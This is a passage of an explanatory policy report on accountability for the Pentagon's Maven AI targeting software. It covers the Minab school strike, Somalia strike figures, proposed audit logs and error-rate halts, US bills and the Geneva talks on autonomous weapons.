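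It has also become harder to find out who is in charge of Maven. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered the term "AI" replaced across the government. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that spokespeople then declined to confirm who directed the Maven programme. An anonymous source said that the director appointed in August no longer held the post and that several other senior jobs were empty. The office may well have a capable acting director, but a committee that wanted to ask about a fault would not know whom to summon.

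### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, calls it the deadliest American targeting error for children this century.

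The school's site was once part of a military compound. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, says that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 satellite image shows bright paint, a football pitch and markings for children's games. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

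The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown walls that were finished in 2017. The image may have been older than reported, or staff may have looked at it without recognising a school.

The simplest explanation is that reviewers never saw the analysts' notes, because the two systems were not connected. But an article by Diane Marie Amann and other legal scholars, summarised in Banner and Backbone, cites indications that commanders approved the strike despite critical warnings in the targeting database itself. These may not be the same warnings as those in the analysts' notes. Connecting the databases is the remedy if reviewers never saw a warning, but better software would not have helped much if they saw one and went ahead.

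About three dozen people took part in the process that led to the strike, and Pentagon investigators reportedly found high confidence throughout it that the building was a military target. If each of 36 people had an independent 10 percent chance of noticing the mistake, the chance that all of them would miss it would be only about 2 percent. But they were relying on the same outdated record, which made it far more likely that they would all miss it.

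The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that it had found "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A criminal court would require stronger proof, and the finding does not bind the United States, but it could help a later prosecution.

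The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the school strike in Iran. The Pentagon said in March that it was investigating. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of its intelligence. In June, Trump was asked about the strike and said, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In October, Bloomberg's sources said the investigation had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the midterm elections. A Pentagon official said the inquiry was continuing. The report was still secret in late November.

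Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that AI had contributed. According to the Hindustan Times summary, they said some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

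Both accounts could be correct. Staff may have relied on Maven for a check it was never designed to make, which would be an error of omission and would not mean that Maven had selected the school as a target. The compound was on the list because of an old classification. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) likewise describes the basic problem as a record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed.

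AI's role remains uncertain. Unnamed officials have claimed that staff relied on it too heavily, but the Pentagon has not confirmed this. Nobody has published what Maven displayed about the site, whether a language model summarised the file, or which warnings each reviewer opened. Investigators with access to the system's logs could probably answer these questions within days.

Oversight worked poorly at every stage of this case. The reviewers who could have stopped the strike did not. The UN mission reported about five months after the 38-day bombing campaign ended, and it had no power to obtain American records. If a weakness in Maven helped cause the strike, the public investigation came far too late to protect anyone at the other 13,000 targets.

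### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Critics sometimes cite Somalia as evidence that AI targeting harms civilians. Maven reached the country in December 2017. The monitoring group Airwars counted 64 strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before that and 153 in the two years after. The civilian deaths it documented rose from at least 25 to at least 79, according to an Intercept article that Banner and Backbone summarises.

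More strikes explain most of that increase. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a rise to 0.52 per strike, and The Intercept lists several other changes that could easily account for that rise. The US government designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", loosened its targeting rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used more private contractors. Trump made the designation in March 2017, so the "before" period already includes about eight months of looser rules.

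It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven, since special operators in Somalia disconnected its first detectors. If the software was off for much of the time, it can't have caused many of the deaths or prevented many others. Namir Shabibi, who reported the figures with Airwars, concluded that there is no evidence AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but the figures can't establish that it increased harm or made targeting less accurate either.

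### The military's case against outside checks

Supporters of faster adoption accept that some tools will fail, but argue that delay kills people too. In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," meaning that the Pentagon should accept less certainty when it buys a weapon so that troops do not have to fight without it.

During the Iran war, AI tools sent threat warnings to special operations drone crews. If an outside office had halted the tools for a week to investigate an error, crews might have flown towards an air defence battery before being warned about it. An auditor would probably not have known which flights depended on the warnings on a given day. Giving outsiders access also exposes secrets to more people, although inspectors and congressional staff can hold security clearances.

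AI could also reduce civilian harm. Just Security, which supports tighter rules, accepts that it may help commanders understand where civilians are and predict the results of a strike. According to the Hindustan Times summary, Palantir built tools after Minab that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Software that compared the 2018 image with the old classification might have caught the mistake in a list of a thousand targets that people had little time to check. No published test shows how often the new tools find such errors or how many false alarms they raise.

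The argument from speed is strong for missile warnings and launchers on the move, but weak for a school on a list that staff had been compiling for years. The building in Minab could not move, so a few more hours spent checking it would have disadvantaged the attackers very little. The argument also applies only to checks that slow a decision down, and keeping a record of the decision does not slow it down.

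### Logs, thresholds, reports and tests

According to Oliverio, witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not guarantee control, and their concerns went beyond weapons that select their own targets. As AI takes on more of the work of identifying and recommending targets, people have less time to intervene. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) discussed in *Questions for Congress* what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

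Senators had already introduced six bills in May and June, which Just Security compares.

| Bill | Sponsors | Requirements most relevant to targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons and Reed | Testing and certification, mainly of autonomous weapons |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | A named commander for each engagement; tests with civilians realistically present |
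| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans on AI nuclear launches, some domestic surveillance and lethal force without human judgment |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Audit records; extra human review of uncertain outputs |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Retained records of targeting decisions |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly and Cotton | A study of how AI affects personnel and their skills |

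Preserved logs are probably the most useful of these ideas for the cost. A good log would record which version of the software produced an output, which records it used and how old they were, what the reviewer opened and changed, and when she approved the output. Storing the text would be cheap. At about four bytes per token, the nearly two billion tokens that Maven's language models process each day would take up about 8 gigabytes, or 3 terabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Images need much more space, but a log can refer to images that the military already stores.

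As Just Security points out, the bills give little detail about what a log must contain. "Records relating to targeting decisions" could mean only the final approval, which would show who was responsible for Minab but not what that person had seen. A command that keeps its own logs and investigates itself may lose a damaging file, so a copy should go automatically to the inspector general. Even then, logs help investigators after a strike but do not prevent one, except perhaps by making reviewers more careful.

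An error-rate threshold could trigger a halt while the war is still going on. Slotkin's bill instead uses error rates to limit waivers. It bans lethal force without human judgment, and the secretary can waive the ban only if the weapon makes no more errors than trained people do. A threshold for halting decision support would require someone to keep measuring errors after deployment.

Suppose a command accepts that 2 percent of nominations are wrong. Each day a separate team re-examines 100 nominations picked at random, and the command halts the software if the team finds six or more errors. If the true error rate is 2 percent, the command will halt the software by chance on only 1.5 percent of days. If a fault raises the rate to 10 percent, the chance of a halt on the first day is 94 percent. But if a fault only doubles the rate to 4 percent, the chance of a halt is 21 percent a day, so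 the fault will probably last several days.

Checking 100 nominations a day at half an hour each takes 50 hours, or full shifts from six or seven people. Over a 38-day campaign there is also a 45 percent chance of at least one needless halt, so the command needs a fallback it has practised. The method works only for frequent errors. If a school is one of a thousand targets on the first day, a random sample of 100 has a 10 percent chance of including it, so every target near a school or hospital needs to be checked.

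Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress set a minimum time for decisions in autonomous lethal engagements. A similar rule could work for software that nominates buildings as targets, where an extra half hour rarely matters, but in missile defence the delay could be deadly. A minimum time ensures only that the reviewer waits, so the reviewer would also need access to the evidence.

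Reports to Congress are slower, and much depends on how their deadlines are set. The House bill would require the Pentagon to submit its Minab report within 30 days of completing it, so the Pentagon could put off the deadline indefinitely by calling its inquiry "ongoing". A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid, and the Pentagon could ask for an extension if it needed one. Gillibrand's bill would let the Pentagon delay notice of some risky AI uses for security reasons, which is sensible during an operation, but that delay needs a limit too.

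Independent testing could find faults earliest, and Schiff's bill would require it however the Pentagon buys a system. The purchasing route matters because test staff told GAO that the armed services could use fast-track purchasing to avoid tests. In February the test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such track. A new duty to test AI would achieve little unless Congress also paid for more testers. Even then, tests before deployment can't cover everything. Maven's early detectors worked much worse in snow, which tests done only in summer would have missed.

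### The pending defence bill

Parts of these proposals went into the annual defence bill, which sets policy for the Pentagon. Section 1647 of the Senate version covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It would sort systems into two tiers by the human judgment they need, require tests in realistic conditions, set up a repository of incident reports and train staff to question, override or disengage an AI's output. The House version would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents. Shared reports could keep one command from using a detector that another already knows is faulty.

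The Senate's central definition, of "ultimate human responsibility", fits weapons better than decision support. It includes being able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". Maven doesn't use force, so an official could argue that any commander who can cancel a strike meets that part of the test. The definition also requires the commander to understand the operational context and ensure that the law is followed, but it sets no minimum time or evidence for either. Just Security found the same gap in all the bills.

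None of this was law by early December. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its version by mid-October, while the Senate text was still the one from its armed services committee. Negotiators still had to agree on a common text after the elections. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (The Legal 500, 2026) calls the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and Iran. Senator Tim Kaine, a committee member, expected the bill to move together with the defence spending bill (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). Democrats have promised close oversight of the Pentagon once they control both chambers, so the AI provisions could return in 2027 even if they are dropped from this bill.

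### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

An international treaty could also limit military AI, but the most advanced talks cover autonomous weapons and leave out decision support. The talks are among the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Banner and Backbone reports that the latest round ended on 21 November 2026. More than 100 states had wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, but the convention works by consensus and Russia objected. The United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty. The parties agreed only to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force, with 2028 as the target.

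The US government and other opponents of a treaty argue that the existing law of war is enough. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states could negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Even if she is right, such a treaty might not have covered the software used in Iran, because the UN's description of a lethal autonomous weapon excludes systems in which a human operator intervenes. An officer who approves a strike on a target nominated by Maven has intervened, even if the officer had ten seconds to decide and an outdated photograph to consult.

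Other UN discussions do cover decision support. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) is a briefing for exchanges held in Geneva in June under a General Assembly resolution on military AI as a whole. The organisation has also documented Israel's use in Gaza of digital tools, some of them based on AI, that a treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not cover. But the June meetings were informal, and states have not begun to negotiate binding rules on software that recommends targets.
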